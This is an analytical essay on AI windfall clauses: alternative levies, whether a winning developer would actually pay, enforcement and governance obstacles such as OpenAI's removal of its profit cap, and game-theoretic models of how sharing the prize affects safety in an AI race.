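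Competition can also pass the gains on to users. OpenAI and Anthropic are in a price war with Chinese companies, according to Semafor's *OpenAI sales growth slows, unnerving investors ahead of planned IPO* (2026). Semafor's *OpenAI annual revenue set to top $40 billion* (2026) describes how customers' interest in cheaper Chinese models has pushed both American companies to release cheaper models of their own. Lower prices benefit users in countries without leading developers, but they reduce what a clause based on profits can collect.

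A windfall clause also collects less if several companies share the profits, so it raises large sums only if one company, or a very small number, comes to dominate. One company earning 2% of GWP would owe $264 billion at 2026 values. Four companies earning 0.5% each would owe about $5 billion apiece, or $20 billion in all, on the same total profits.

### Other ways to collect

A levy on something other than profits could raise money sooner. The table applies a 1% rate to revenue and shares, chosen only for comparison, and Valenti's proposed rate to electricity.

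| Base | Rate | What it would raise |
|---|---|---|
| Profits | The brackets above | Nothing at present |
| Revenue | 1% | About $1.1 billion a year from OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Shares | 1% of the company, once | About $27.5 billion on paper from the same two companies |
| Data-centre electricity | $2 to $5 per megawatt-hour | $1 billion to $5 billion a year worldwide by the end of the decade |

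Companies can't easily avoid a levy on revenue by reinvesting, but they have to pay it even while they lose money. It also requires a common definition of revenue. Dina notes that Anthropic includes sales made through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. Valenti objects to any charge on each use of AI, because the price of a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year. A fixed fee would soon exceed the price, and a fee that fell with the price would raise less and less. This objection is weaker against a percentage of total revenue. OpenAI's revenue almost tripled in a year despite aggressive price cuts, because customers used so much more.

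Shares have value before a company makes any profit. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion in November, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). O'Keefe and colleagues suggest basing payments on a company's market value, which managers cannot push down without upsetting shareholders, or giving the distributor bonds that turn into shares only when the company earns a windfall. They hoped that paying in shares would also reassure new investors, who might otherwise prefer companies that had not signed.

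A former equity analyst doubted this in the discussion under *FHI Report*, an online summary of the proposal. A company that owes $1 billion in cash can sell $1 billion of new shares to pay it, and a company that owes shares can spend cash on buying others back, so the cost to investors is the same. If newly issued shares were exempt from the clause, a start-up could sell so many of them that the clause applied to only about 1% of the company. A reply suggested that the company place "super-junior" shares in a trust at signing, when they are worth little. Owners of such shares are paid last, so the shares become valuable only if the company does extremely well. This would settle ownership early, but someone would still bear the cost if the windfall arrived.

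Valenti, a product manager who says he is not an economist, would charge the operators of large AI data centres for the electricity they use. The levy would apply to sites of at least 25 megawatts that mainly run AI chips. Sites under common ownership would count as one, so operators could not avoid the levy by building many small ones. At $2 per megawatt-hour, Abilene would pay $18 million to $20 million a year at full size, about 4% of its power bill. The levy does not depend on whose model is running or whether anyone makes a profit, and an operator cannot easily move a finished data centre abroad. But companies can choose where to build the next one, so Valenti insists that the rate stay very low.

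He therefore expects most of the money to come from his own version of the windfall clause. It applies once a company's profits reach 0.25% of GWP, a higher threshold than in the 2020 schedule. The company would pay 1% of profits above that level, 10% of profits above 0.5% of GWP and 25% of profits above 1%. A company with profits of 2% of GWP would pay about 15% of them in total, compared with 10% under the 2020 schedule. Companies could sign up voluntarily, as with the original clause, though he would eventually make it law.

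The money from both of his charges would go into a national fund for the citizens of the country that set it up, beginning with the United States. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that taxes on AI profits also tend to leave most of the money with the country that hosts the successful company. They would accept a well-designed global tax in place of the windfall clause, but not a poorly designed national one. A levy on American data centres could start raising money years before any company reached the windfall clause's trigger, but foreign governments would have no claim to the money unless the United States chose to share it.

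## Whether the payer would still pay after winning

A state that agrees to give up a rival AI project for a share of future profits must abandon the project before it gets any money. By the time the payment is due, the state may have gone ten years without a frontier model of its own and may be trying to collect from the most powerful company in the world.

### A promise that gets more expensive

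Signing a windfall clause costs a company little. After the windfall, the company has already benefited from the goodwill and must now make the payments, which under the 2020 schedule are $264 billion a year at profits of 2% of gross world product. The company may have meant its promise when it made it and still prefer to break it later, a problem economists call *time inconsistency*.

Whether a winning developer would still pay depends partly on what it still needs from others. A developer that relies on foreign suppliers, foreign customers and staff who care about its reputation has reasons to keep its word. It would have far fewer reasons if its AI could replace the suppliers and staff, and if the customers had no other supplier.

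Recipients can anticipate this and will discount the promise. In the introduction's example, a state would gain 4 more by helping a rival than by staying, so a promise of 5 will keep it in only if it thinks the payer is more than 80% likely to pay.

For the payment to arrive, the firm's managers have to honour the promise, its shareholders have to let them, and its home government has to let the money leave the country. If each has an independent 90% chance of cooperating, the chance of payment is about 73%. A promise of 5 is then worth about 3.6, which is too little to stop the state from helping the rival. To prevent that, the firm would have to promise about 5.5.

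### Whether a court could make the firm pay

John Bridge, who wrote *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* as a law student, doubts that English courts could enforce a windfall clause. A company that breaks a contract in England usually owes *expectation damages*, enough money to put the other side in the position it would have been in if the company had kept its promise. When the loss is uncertain, the court estimates the odds but ignores possibilities it considers "remote speculation".

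If the company breaks the contract before the windfall, for instance by selling a promising AI system to someone who has not signed, the distributor would have to persuade a judge that a company with ordinary profits was about to earn more than 1% of world output. A sceptical judge could award almost nothing. The best evidence would be in the company's own records, but the company might have deliberately avoided keeping them.

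A court can also order a company to do what it promised, a remedy called *specific performance*. English judges grant it at their discretion, usually only when money would not make up for the loss. A windfall clause is a promise to pay money, so a judge may well decide that damages are enough. Judges also refuse the remedy if the company received nothing in return for its promise, or if the order would make the company break a contract with an honest third party. Specific performance is therefore unavailable for a system that the company has already sold to an honest buyer.

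Bridge concludes that a rational company would often break the contract deliberately. Suppose a company owes $264 billion and thinks it has a 30% chance of losing in court. Its expected bill if it breaks the contract is $79 billion plus legal fees, so it expects to save up to $185 billion.

Bridge acknowledges that this leaves out damage to the company's reputation, political retaliation and any wish managers have to keep their word. He also accepts that judges are unlikely to be sceptical of a windfall that has already happened. A distributor has a much simpler case when it claims a share of last year's profits than when it claims a share of profits that nobody has made yet. His objection is therefore strongest in the years just before a windfall.

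Bridge considers several fixes. The contract could send disputes about the odds of a windfall to a panel of experts, but the company would try to appoint sceptics and would know more about its own prospects than the panel did. O'Keefe suggested that both sides declare in the contract that a windfall is a realistic possibility, so the company could not deny it later. Bridge thinks a court would probably refuse to enforce this, because the company could face billions in damages over a payment it might never have had to make, and English courts strike out penalties out of proportion to the other side's legitimate interest. He has more hope for a clause that pays in a special class of shares, because the courts treat some shares as irreplaceable and are more willing to order a company to hand them over.

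After the windfall, the danger is that the company can afford almost any legal defence. The AI safety researcher Jan Leike made this point in 2020, in a critique that O'Keefe later posted online as *Jan Leike on the windfall clause*. A company making $11 trillion a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion to escape the clause for a single year. If its drafters had a budget of $10 million, the company could spend a million times as much.

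Leike looked for a precedent but found no close match. In the "McLibel" case, McDonald's sued two campaigners, who spent about £30,000 over ten years while the company allegedly spent several million dollars. Even there, the company outspent the campaigners by less than a thousand to one. The campaigners lost, although the judge upheld some of their claims.

Leike's figures fit a clause that takes everything above $1 trillion. Under the 2020 schedule, the same company would owe about $2 trillion in 2026 dollars, so it would have a fifth as much to gain by escaping the clause. It could still outspend the drafters by about 200,000 to one.

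O'Keefe (2022) was "not very sold on this critique", partly because the company would not be the only rich party. Those who stood to receive trillions would also have reason to spend heavily on the case, and governments might too. This is a good answer for the trial, but wealthy recipients could not close a loophole in a contract written cheaply decades earlier.

O'Keefe would give the claim to one recipient or a few, because billions of individual claimants would struggle to organise a lawsuit. He would also make the company pay the other side's legal fees, and copy the terms in loan agreements that govern a borrower's accounts and where it is based. His "gold standard" is to turn the claim into a security, which investors could buy and sell. They would presumably insist on payment. But a state that sold its claim would get its money early, so it would lose nothing further by joining a rival.

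O'Keefe and colleagues also consider a winner that bribes or threatens judges and lawmakers. They suggest choosing courts in countries with reliable legal systems and giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the company in litigation. But a company willing to threaten judges would be unlikely to share its best AI with the people suing it. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that a contract cannot ensure the rule of law survives.

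### Shareholders who did not make the promise

Managers sign a windfall clause, but the money comes from shareholders. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues that the clause would mainly benefit managers, leaving them with more wealth and power than ordinary corporate governance would allow. Shareholders who accepted this argument would have a reason to oppose the clause from the start.

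People who buy shares after a company signs the clause would gain by getting rid of it, and the gain increases as the windfall approaches. They know about the clause when they buy, and a commenter under *FHI Report* argued that they would have no right to complain. In the same discussion, a former equity analyst considered an investment that returns 20% before tax. After corporate tax of 25% and a clause that takes 50% of the pre-tax return, the top rate in the 2020 schedule, the investors keep 5%. At the 20% rate they would keep 11%, and with no clause they would keep 15%.

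Bridge describes how a determined owner might escape the clause. The owner privately believes that one business unit has an 80% chance of soon producing something that triggers it. The company sells the unit to a second company, which has not signed the clause, and takes shares in the buyer as payment. It then passes those shares to its own shareholders as a dividend. The shareholders still have a stake in the unit, but the clause no longer covers its profits.

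To get the sale reversed, the distributor would have to prove what the unit was worth on the day of the sale and that this was enough to trigger the clause. It would also have to prove that the seller was at least negligent and that the buyer acted in bad faith. English courts can ignore a buyer that is obviously a sham. They can also undo sales meant to cheat creditors, but only if the buyer paid far too little, which is hard to show when few people believe a windfall is coming.

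### What happened to OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI's profit cap, the closest thing to a real windfall clause at a leading AI company, lasted six years. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and set up a "capped-profit" company in 2019 to raise money. Investors could earn returns up to a limit, and the nonprofit would receive anything above it. O'Keefe and colleagues cited this arrangement in 2020 as a precedent for their proposal. It looked more secure than a contract with an outside charity because the nonprofit also controlled the company.

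OpenAI removed the cap in a restructuring completed on 28 October 2025. The for-profit became a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received ordinary shares in it. In *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, valued the shares at about $130 billion and said the Foundation would get more if the company reached a valuation milestone. He presented the change as a simpler structure that gave the nonprofit "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives."

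A cap and a block of shares pay out in different circumstances. The Foundation's stake was 26% in July 2026, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026). Suppose, for illustration, that a cap limited the investors' total returns to $1 trillion.

| Total gains to divide | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share with 26% of the company |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
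| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The Foundation's shares are worth more than the profit cap in any ordinary outcome, and the Foundation can spend money from them years earlier. But the cap is worth far more after an extreme success, which is the case people propose windfall clauses for. In that case, the restructuring moved most of the money from the nonprofit to investors.

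Taylor's announcement does not mention pressure from investors, but they had a clear reason to want the cap removed, because a cap makes a company's shares less valuable to anyone who expects it to do extremely well. OpenAI was losing money and needed to keep selling shares. It removed the cap before it had won anything, so a pledge may be in danger well before the windfall, while the company still depends on investors' money. Some supporters of the windfall clause, however, expect that firms will not want to leave one in the middle of a race.

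The OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit, kept as much as it did partly because public officials could object. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated with OpenAI for nearly a year and obtained 20 concessions, which Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring, has tracked. The Foundation holds a special class of stock that lets it appoint and remove the company's directors, and the company needs the Foundation's written consent to change its mission or sell important assets.

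A private lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, achieved less. He tried to undo the conversion, but the judge dismissed the case after a jury found that he had sued too late, as Fortune (2026) reported in June. No official represented people outside the United States in the negotiations, even though OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity. OpenAI's agreement with California requires the nonprofit to hold its charitable assets for the benefit of Californians.

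By September 2026 the Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth close to $200 billion. At the company's November valuation of $1.25 trillion, the stake would be worth $325 billion. OpenAI had filed confidentially in June to sell shares to the public, and Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers would survive the sale.

The Foundation has been slow to spend. In March it announced plans to give away at least $1 billion over the following year, about half a percent of what its stake was worth in September. American law requires a private foundation to distribute about 5% a year, which would be $10 billion. The critics have an obvious interest in finding fault, but they also say that most of the concessions they assessed were kept or probably kept. The Foundation has chosen to fund health, work on the economic effects of AI, resilience against AI risks, and support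 for communities. A government that decides not to back a rival project can expect nothing from the Foundation in return.

Google kept a smaller promise. Before going public in 2004, it said it would contribute about 1% of its equity and profits to a foundation, and O'Keefe and colleagues report that it did so the next year.

### What the home government can stop

A government may stop a firm from delivering what it promised, even if the firm and its shareholders still want to. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic did not restore them until 1 July. Its partners abroad lost access even though Anthropic had not changed its mind about providing it. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October) describes the episode, and the Brennan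 Center (2026) called the order a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners".

Studying the rules would not have protected the partners. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, called the order a "standardless export letter based on contested technical facts and personality conflicts". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that month that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but with safeguards against arbitrary decisions.

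OpenAI faced the same difficulty two weeks later. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a few organisations that the government had vetted. OpenAI said that this should not become the long-term default. In early August the administration reportedly finished a framework for such releases and declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only.

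The June order lasted 19 days and concerned models. It is strong evidence about promises to share access to AI but weaker evidence about promises of money, which export controls on technology do not cover. A company's home government could still stop the money by imposing sanctions on the recipient or by taxing the profits before the company gives them away. Raising the tax on profits of $2.53 trillion by ten percentage points would take an extra $253 billion, almost as much as the company would owe under the clause.

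O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a private contract cannot override a tax. They leave open whether a signatory could deduct its windfall payments from its taxable income, and they worry that paying both the taxes and the windfall obligation in full would be too heavy a burden. They would let a signatory that already paid a suitable tax ask an independent global body to reduce its windfall obligation, but it would still have to pay its national taxes whatever that body decided.

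Governments may also want part of the company itself. OpenAI has proposed that several AI companies each give the Trump administration a 5% stake. A 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth about $62 billion at its November valuation. As of September, OpenAI had not said whether it would issue new shares or use existing ones, possibly including the Foundation's. If the Foundation supplied the shares, money intended for humanity would go to one government.

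A home government is more likely to allow a payment if it shares the payer's aim. The United States might welcome payments that kept Kazakhstan or Indonesia out of a Chinese project, but block payments to a state it regarded as China's partner. The state whose defection most worries the United States could therefore be least able to rely on an American company's promise.

### A world fund that companies are free to ignore

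Governments have already tried asking companies worldwide for a share of their profits or revenue. Companies develop drugs, cosmetics, seeds and other products using the genetic sequences of plants, animals and microbes, which researchers store in online databases. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* describes the system that 196 governments adopted to share the proceeds, including the Cali Fund, which opened in February 2025. At least half the money is for indigenous peoples and local communities. Covington's *The Cali Fund and Why Legal Certainty Matters for Life Sciences R&D* (2025) notes that AI companies are among those invited to contribute.

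The Cali Fund's *2025 Annual Narrative Progress Report* (2026) gives the suggested rates as 1% of profits or 0.1% of revenue. They apply to companies in the relevant sectors that pass at least two of three tests, averaged over three years:

- total assets above $20 million
- sales above $50 million
- profit above $5 million

A company with $1 billion in revenue and $100 million in profit would owe $1 million by either method. Unlike the windfall clause, this formula would apply to many businesses immediately. But the governments agreed only that companies "should" pay.

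The Cali Fund's report for 2025 records only one contribution and, from a different organisation, one intention to pledge. The contribution was $1,000 from a company called TierraViva AI, according to Carbon Brief's *Cali Fund aiming to raise billions for nature receives first donation*. At the suggested rates, a company with revenue of $1 million would owe $1,000, but the fund does not expect companies that small to pay. The fund could not afford to set up its own secretariat, so staff on partial loan from the convention ran the fund.

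Inf'OGM's *The Cali Fund, one year on* found that this was still the fund's only contribution more than a year after its launch. Companies complained that the rules and the incentives to pay were unclear. In June 2026, eight countries and the European Union called for governments and businesses to work together more closely to secure contributions, according to Carbon Pulse's *LCAW26* (2026).

The Cali Fund tests whether companies will pay when governments set a rate but nobody can sue them for ignoring it. None of the companies had signed a contract, so the fund does not show whether they would break one. A windfall clause would at least give a named distributor a legal claim. But if companies will not volunteer 0.1% of revenue, an AI company is unlikely to volunteer a tenth of its profits after the windfall has arrived.

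### Devices that bind the payer

A promise is more credible if the payer hands something over early or gives someone else the power to enforce it. Five devices could do this, but each leaves at least one of the three promisers a way to avoid paying.

| Device | Whom it binds | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Shares handed over in advance | The firm and its existing shareholders | The firm issues many new shares or moves its best assets elsewhere |
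| Independent trust | The firm's managers and shareholders | The firm gains influence over the trustees |
| Money in escrow | Whoever deposited it, up to that amount | A government freezes the account |
| National law | Firms and shareholders in that country | The legislature repeals it, or firms move |
| Treaty | The home government | The state withdraws or never passes the necessary laws |

Shares avoid much of the timing problem because the firm gives them up while they are still cheap. But a recipient needs shares in the company that eventually wins, so every plausible winner has to take part. If a company doubles its number of shares, a 5% holding shrinks to 2.5%. The contract could promise extra shares to prevent this, but that would make the company less attractive to new investors. O'Keefe and colleagues would give recipients non-voting shares, so recipients could not vote to stop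 a harmful sale.

A trust can hold the shares for the recipients, outside the company's control. Bridge also considers a trust over the AI itself, which would give the distributor part-ownership of a system as soon as the company developed it. Unlike a claim under an ordinary contract, this claim could still hold against someone who bought the system, but someone would have to prove that a particular system was the valuable one. Trustees also have to be independent of the company. The OpenAI Foundation is not a trust, but it illustrates the danger, because in September 2026 all but one of its directors also sat on the board of the company they were supposed to oversee. OpenAI had until late October to appoint a second director who served only the Foundation.

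With escrow, a neutral agent already holds the money and releases it when the recipient meets the agreed terms, so nobody has to sue the payer. However, the payer can deposit only money it has. A single year's payment of $264 billion would be more than twice the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so escrow suits smaller payments that begin before the windfall. An agent in a neutral country would be safer from the payer's government than one in the payer's own country, although the US can often block dollar payments because they usually pass through American banks.

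A national law applies even to companies that would never sign a clause, and O'Keefe and colleagues expect companies to obey a tax more reliably than a pledge. But in the discussion under *FHI Report*, O'Keefe preferred company pledges, partly because he thought they were easier to make permanent. OpenAI's cap counts against that view. A law isn't permanent either, because the legislature that passed it can change or repeal it, and a company with trillions of dollars would lobby for that. Voters in the home country may also prefer to keep the money once they see how much there is.

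A treaty is the only one of the five that binds the home government directly. Its members could promise to let the payments through and not to tax them away. The promise would have to be more definite than the Cali Fund's "should", and each state would need laws requiring its own companies to pay. If the home state later withdrew, the others could cut off its access to chips, minerals or their markets, but the threat of this would deter it only if it still needed those things.

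Combining the devices would cover more of the risk. Several leading companies could place shares in a trust based in a neutral country, under a treaty in which their home governments agreed not to interfere. The companies could then avoid paying only by diluting the shares or moving assets out of the business, and the governments could interfere only by openly breaking the treaty. A state that expects the winner to need nobody's cooperation should still put little weight on these protections, and may reasonably prefer a smaller payment now.

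## How sharing the prize changes an AI race

Even a payment made only after the race can make developers more careful during it, because losing is less bad if the winner has to share. Game theorists have built several models of such a race, which mostly support sharing money. Sharing technology is riskier, because it can bring a rival close enough to the leader that both become careless.

### A race in which caution costs speed

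*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

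A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between the teams. When e is 0, a team does not care which team succeeds, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities. The leader would like to be as safe as possible, but if it is too careful, the second team can overtake it by being less careful. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is also what it can then expect to gain. If it accepts defeat, it gets (1 − e)s. It therefore stays behind as long as

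(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ/e.

So the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, its safety level is 0.4, and the race has a 60% chance of ending in disaster. If enmity were only 0.2, the leader could be completely safe with the same lead.

### Adding a windfall clause

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by every firm to give a share of the prize, τ, to good causes if it wins. *Donation enmity* (e_wc) measures how bad a firm thinks this donation is compared with a disaster. At 0, the firm values the donation as much as keeping the money, and at 1, it thinks the donation is as bad as a disaster.

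If the AI works, the winner gets 1 − τe_wc and each loser gets (1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − e_wc). The gap between winning and losing is now (1 − τ)e, where before it was e. Bova and colleagues express the change as two factors:

- λπ = 1 − τe_wc, which scales down everyone's payoffs.
- λe = (1 − τ)/(1 − τe_wc), which scales down enmity.

The first factor applies equally to winners and losers, so it affects whether a firm wants to sign but not how safe it chooses to be. The leader's safety becomes Δ/(λe·e), again capped at 1.

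A leader with an advantage of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.4. If the firms pledge half the prize and donation enmity is 0.4, effective enmity falls to 0.31 and the leader's safety rises to 0.64. The pledge makes success worth a fifth less to the leader, but the leader's expected payoff still rises from 0.4 to 0.51 because success is much more likely.

This works only because both firms value the donation equally. If the winner can send the money to causes only it likes, or to a fund its own managers control, its rival gains nothing. The gap between winning and losing is then as wide as before, and both firms are just as tempted to cut corners.

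### Why firms might pledge everything

Bova and colleagues' main example has two firms, an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 2. Each firm's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. In 56% of races the leader is at least 0.5 ahead and can be completely safe. In the other 44%, its safety averages 0.48. Average safety over all races is 0.77, so nearly one race in four ends in disaster. Before a firm knows whether it will lead, its expected payoff is

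(½ × 0.77) + (½ × 0.5 × 0.77) = 0.58.

Now suppose both firms pledge the whole prize. Neither gains anything by winning, so both can be completely safe, and each gets 1 − e_wc whoever wins. They prefer this to the ordinary race if 1 − e_wc is more than 0.58, which means donation enmity (e_wc) must be below about 0.42. A purely selfish firm could therefore pledge the whole prize, as long as it regards the donation as less than about 42% as bad as a disaster.

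A small pledge does much less. Even at profits of 2% of gross world product, the 2020 schedule takes only about 10% of them. With a donation enmity of 0.4, a 10% pledge would raise average safety in this example only from 77% to 78% and leave the firms no better off. The 2020 clause is easy to sign because its rates are low, but for the same reason it would do little to make a race safer.

### Signing once the leader is known

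Firms might wait to sign until they know who is ahead. Let s be the leader's safety without a clause, and suppose it is below 1. A clause raises it to s/λe, which reaches 1 when λe is no greater than s:

(1 − τ)/(1 − τe_wc) ≤ s.

Solving for τ gives the smallest pledge that makes the leader completely safe:

τ = (1 − s)/(1 − e_wc·s).

The leader's expected payoff is s without the clause and 1 − τe_wc with it, so it accepts if τe_wc is no more than 1 − s. Putting the smallest pledge into this condition and simplifying gives

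e_wc ≤ 1/(1 + s).

Since s is below 1, the leader always accepts if donation enmity is 0.5 or less. Whenever the leader gains from a clause, the other firms do too. The table uses a donation enmity of 0.5, which is too high for the firms in the earlier example to accept a full pledge in advance.

| Leader's safety, and its payoff, without a clause | Smallest pledge for full safety | Leader's payoff with that pledge | Highest donation enmity the leader accepts |
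|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| 0.4 | 75% | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 46% | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| 0.9 | 18% | 0.91 | 0.53 |

A leader comfortably ahead in the race gains almost nothing from a windfall clause. If its lead already lets it take full safety precautions, it would refuse any pledge that cost it something.

### Why danger makes the clause more attractive

Firms accept a full pledge in advance as long as their donation enmity is no higher than 1 minus their expected payoff without the pledge. That payoff falls as a race becomes more dangerous, so the firms have less to lose by promising the prize away. The following figures come from Bova and colleagues' formulas.

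| Race | Average safety | Expected payoff without a clause | Firms accept a full pledge if donation enmity is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms, maximum capability 2, enmity 0.5 | 77% | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| The same, with five firms | 55% | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| The same, with two firms and an enmity of 1 | 58% | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| The same, with two firms and a maximum capability of 1 | 58% | 0.44 | 0.56 |

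A lower maximum capability makes the race more dangerous because the firms are closer together, so each can gain more by taking risks. With five firms, the limit of 0.67 is higher than the enmity of 0.5. These firms would sign even if they liked the donation less than a rival's victory, because a full pledge removes a 45% chance of disaster.

This assumes that the firms agree about the danger. A firm that thinks its AI will be safe however fast it is developed sees only the cost of the pledge. Bova and colleagues also warn policymakers not to make a race more dangerous in the hope of getting more signatures, since the negotiations might fail.

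### What "credible" leaves out

Bova and colleagues call the windfall clause "highly credible". They mean that firms will not want to quit mid-race when they learn who is ahead, and they assume that the winner then pays. If firms think there is only a 73% chance of payment, as in the earlier example of three independent promises, a full pledge has the same effect as a pledge of 73%. At a donation enmity of 0.4, average safety is then 91% instead of 100%, and the firms are barely better off than with no clause.

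Even the narrower claim is doubtful, because it compares the donation enmity that firms would accept in advance with the average they would accept after learning their positions. An average doesn't show that some leaders would rather leave. In the two-firm example, with a donation enmity of 0.4, a leader bound by a full pledge gets 0.6. Without a clause, it would get more than 0.6 whenever its lead exceeded 0.3, which happens in 72% of races.

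Most of those departures would not cause a disaster. In 56% of races the leader would be completely safe anyway, so the recipients would lose their money but the race would be no more dangerous. In the other 16%, safety would fall to between 0.6 and 1. A smaller pledge could keep these leaders in, but the clause has to bind the other leaders if anyone else is counting on the money.

The clause also takes effect only if every competitor signs. This prevents a firm from benefiting from a safer race without pledging anything itself, but it lets any single firm block the arrangement, such as a developer whose government forbids it to sign.

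Finally, the model assumes that the players are firms and the prize is divisible. A government may fear a rival's military or political advantage more than the loss of profits. Suppose the winner can share only half of the prize because the other half is indivisible power. At a donation enmity of 0.4, giving away all of the divisible half raises average safety from 77% to 85%. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries in a similar way in its appendix. The loser gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage, so a treaty would have to reduce W as well as share the money.

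### When the danger does not deter anyone

A leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model can make disaster less likely by being careful. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers a harsher case, in which two players are each about to deploy AGI and a disaster would hurt both equally, whoever caused it. If the first player to deploy does so safely, the second still gets a share S of the value. Their expected payoffs are:

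- First to deploy: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Second: SπV − (1 − π)D

V is the value of the AI, π is the chance that it is safe, D is the loss from a disaster and I is the cost of deploying. The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares being first with being second. Each player wants to go first once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is.

Suppose I is 10, D is 100 and π is one half. If the second player gets nothing, each player will deploy once the AI is worth 20, even though deploying has a positive expected value only above 120. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region". If the second player gets a quarter of the value, the players hold back until the AI is worth 40. With a share of about 45%, the two thresholds meet at 220 and the region disappears. Tan suggests sharing the prize through windfall clauses and making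 developers liable for damage.

The required share is large, but paying the rival is more effective than donating to charity because it both lowers the value of winning and raises the value of losing. If the winner gives the rival half the prize, going first brings no material advantage.

Sharing the prize does not remove every reason to go first, because a player may believe that its AI would be safer than its rival's. If it thinks its own AI has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 40% chance, going first reduces its expected loss from disaster by 10, which is enough to cover the cost of deploying. Such a player would go first at any value of V, even if the two had agreed to split the prize equally. Tan notes that leaders of major AI companies have justified taking part in the race this way.

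Tan's result applies when each player expects that if it holds back, the other will deploy. He cites earlier work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which players decide whether to cooperate before the race begins. There, the prospect of a bad enough disaster can make mutual restraint stable. Shared danger may therefore help sustain an agreement, but it does little once the members have started to race.

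*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) has a related result for firms that divide their resources between speed and safety: above a critical market size, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. If that is right, a pledge to share a large enough part of the prize might bring the market back below that size.

### How much of the speed comes from the prize

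Even if sharing the prize weakens one motive for racing, others may remain. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to separate these motives by modeling three AI labs that compete for a commercial prize. A lab that arrives early is more likely to win, and it bears only a third of the extra danger its speed creates.

Gan starts with a scenario in which the labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. Gan then removes the link between speed and the prize, giving each lab a one-in-three chance of winning no matter when it finishes. Splitting the prize equally would give the labs the same incentives.

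| Arrangement | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race for the prize | 18 months | 75% |
| Half as much advantage from arriving early | 29 months | 49% |
| No advantage from arriving early | 55 months | 12% |
| One common speed rule for all three | 69 months | 6% |

If competitors split half the prize equally and the winner took the other half, the incentive to hurry would fall at equilibrium by as much as if the advantage of arriving early were halved. By this calculation, an agreement to share only half the prize would still be worth having.

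Gan presents these results as consequences of a scenario, not as forecasts. If each lab first had to take into account all the danger its own research creates, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 33%, leaving less risk for prize-sharing to remove. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe, removing the contest closes 69% of the gap between racing and the common rule, compared with more than 90% in the main case.

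Safety requirements alone do not remove the prize for winning the race. In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit their speed. In Gan's model, making every lab spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5% lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 54%, partly because the labs respond by racing faster.

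### Paying a possible entrant to stay out

The same models can be used to estimate how much keeping a new rival out is worth to the existing developers. In the earlier example, two firms race with a maximum capability of 2 and an enmity of 0.5. If a third developer, as capable on average as the others, joins the race, average safety falls from 77% to 68%, and the expected payoff for each of the first two falls from 0.58 to 0.46.

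The newcomer would also expect 0.46. If it stays out and feels the same enmity toward the winner, it would expect 0.39. A payment worth 0.07 would be enough to keep it out, provided it loses the payment if it enters. The first two firms would gain 0.24 between them, over three times what they pay. At an enmity of 1, the payment needed rises to 0.16 and their gain to 0.27, so the deal is still worthwhile but much less favorable.

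Bova and colleagues' windfall clause would not deter new rivals by itself, because it pays good causes whether or not a new rival enters. But the two firms already in the race could promise that whichever of them wins will pay a third firm if it stays out, so they would not have to argue in advance about who should pay.

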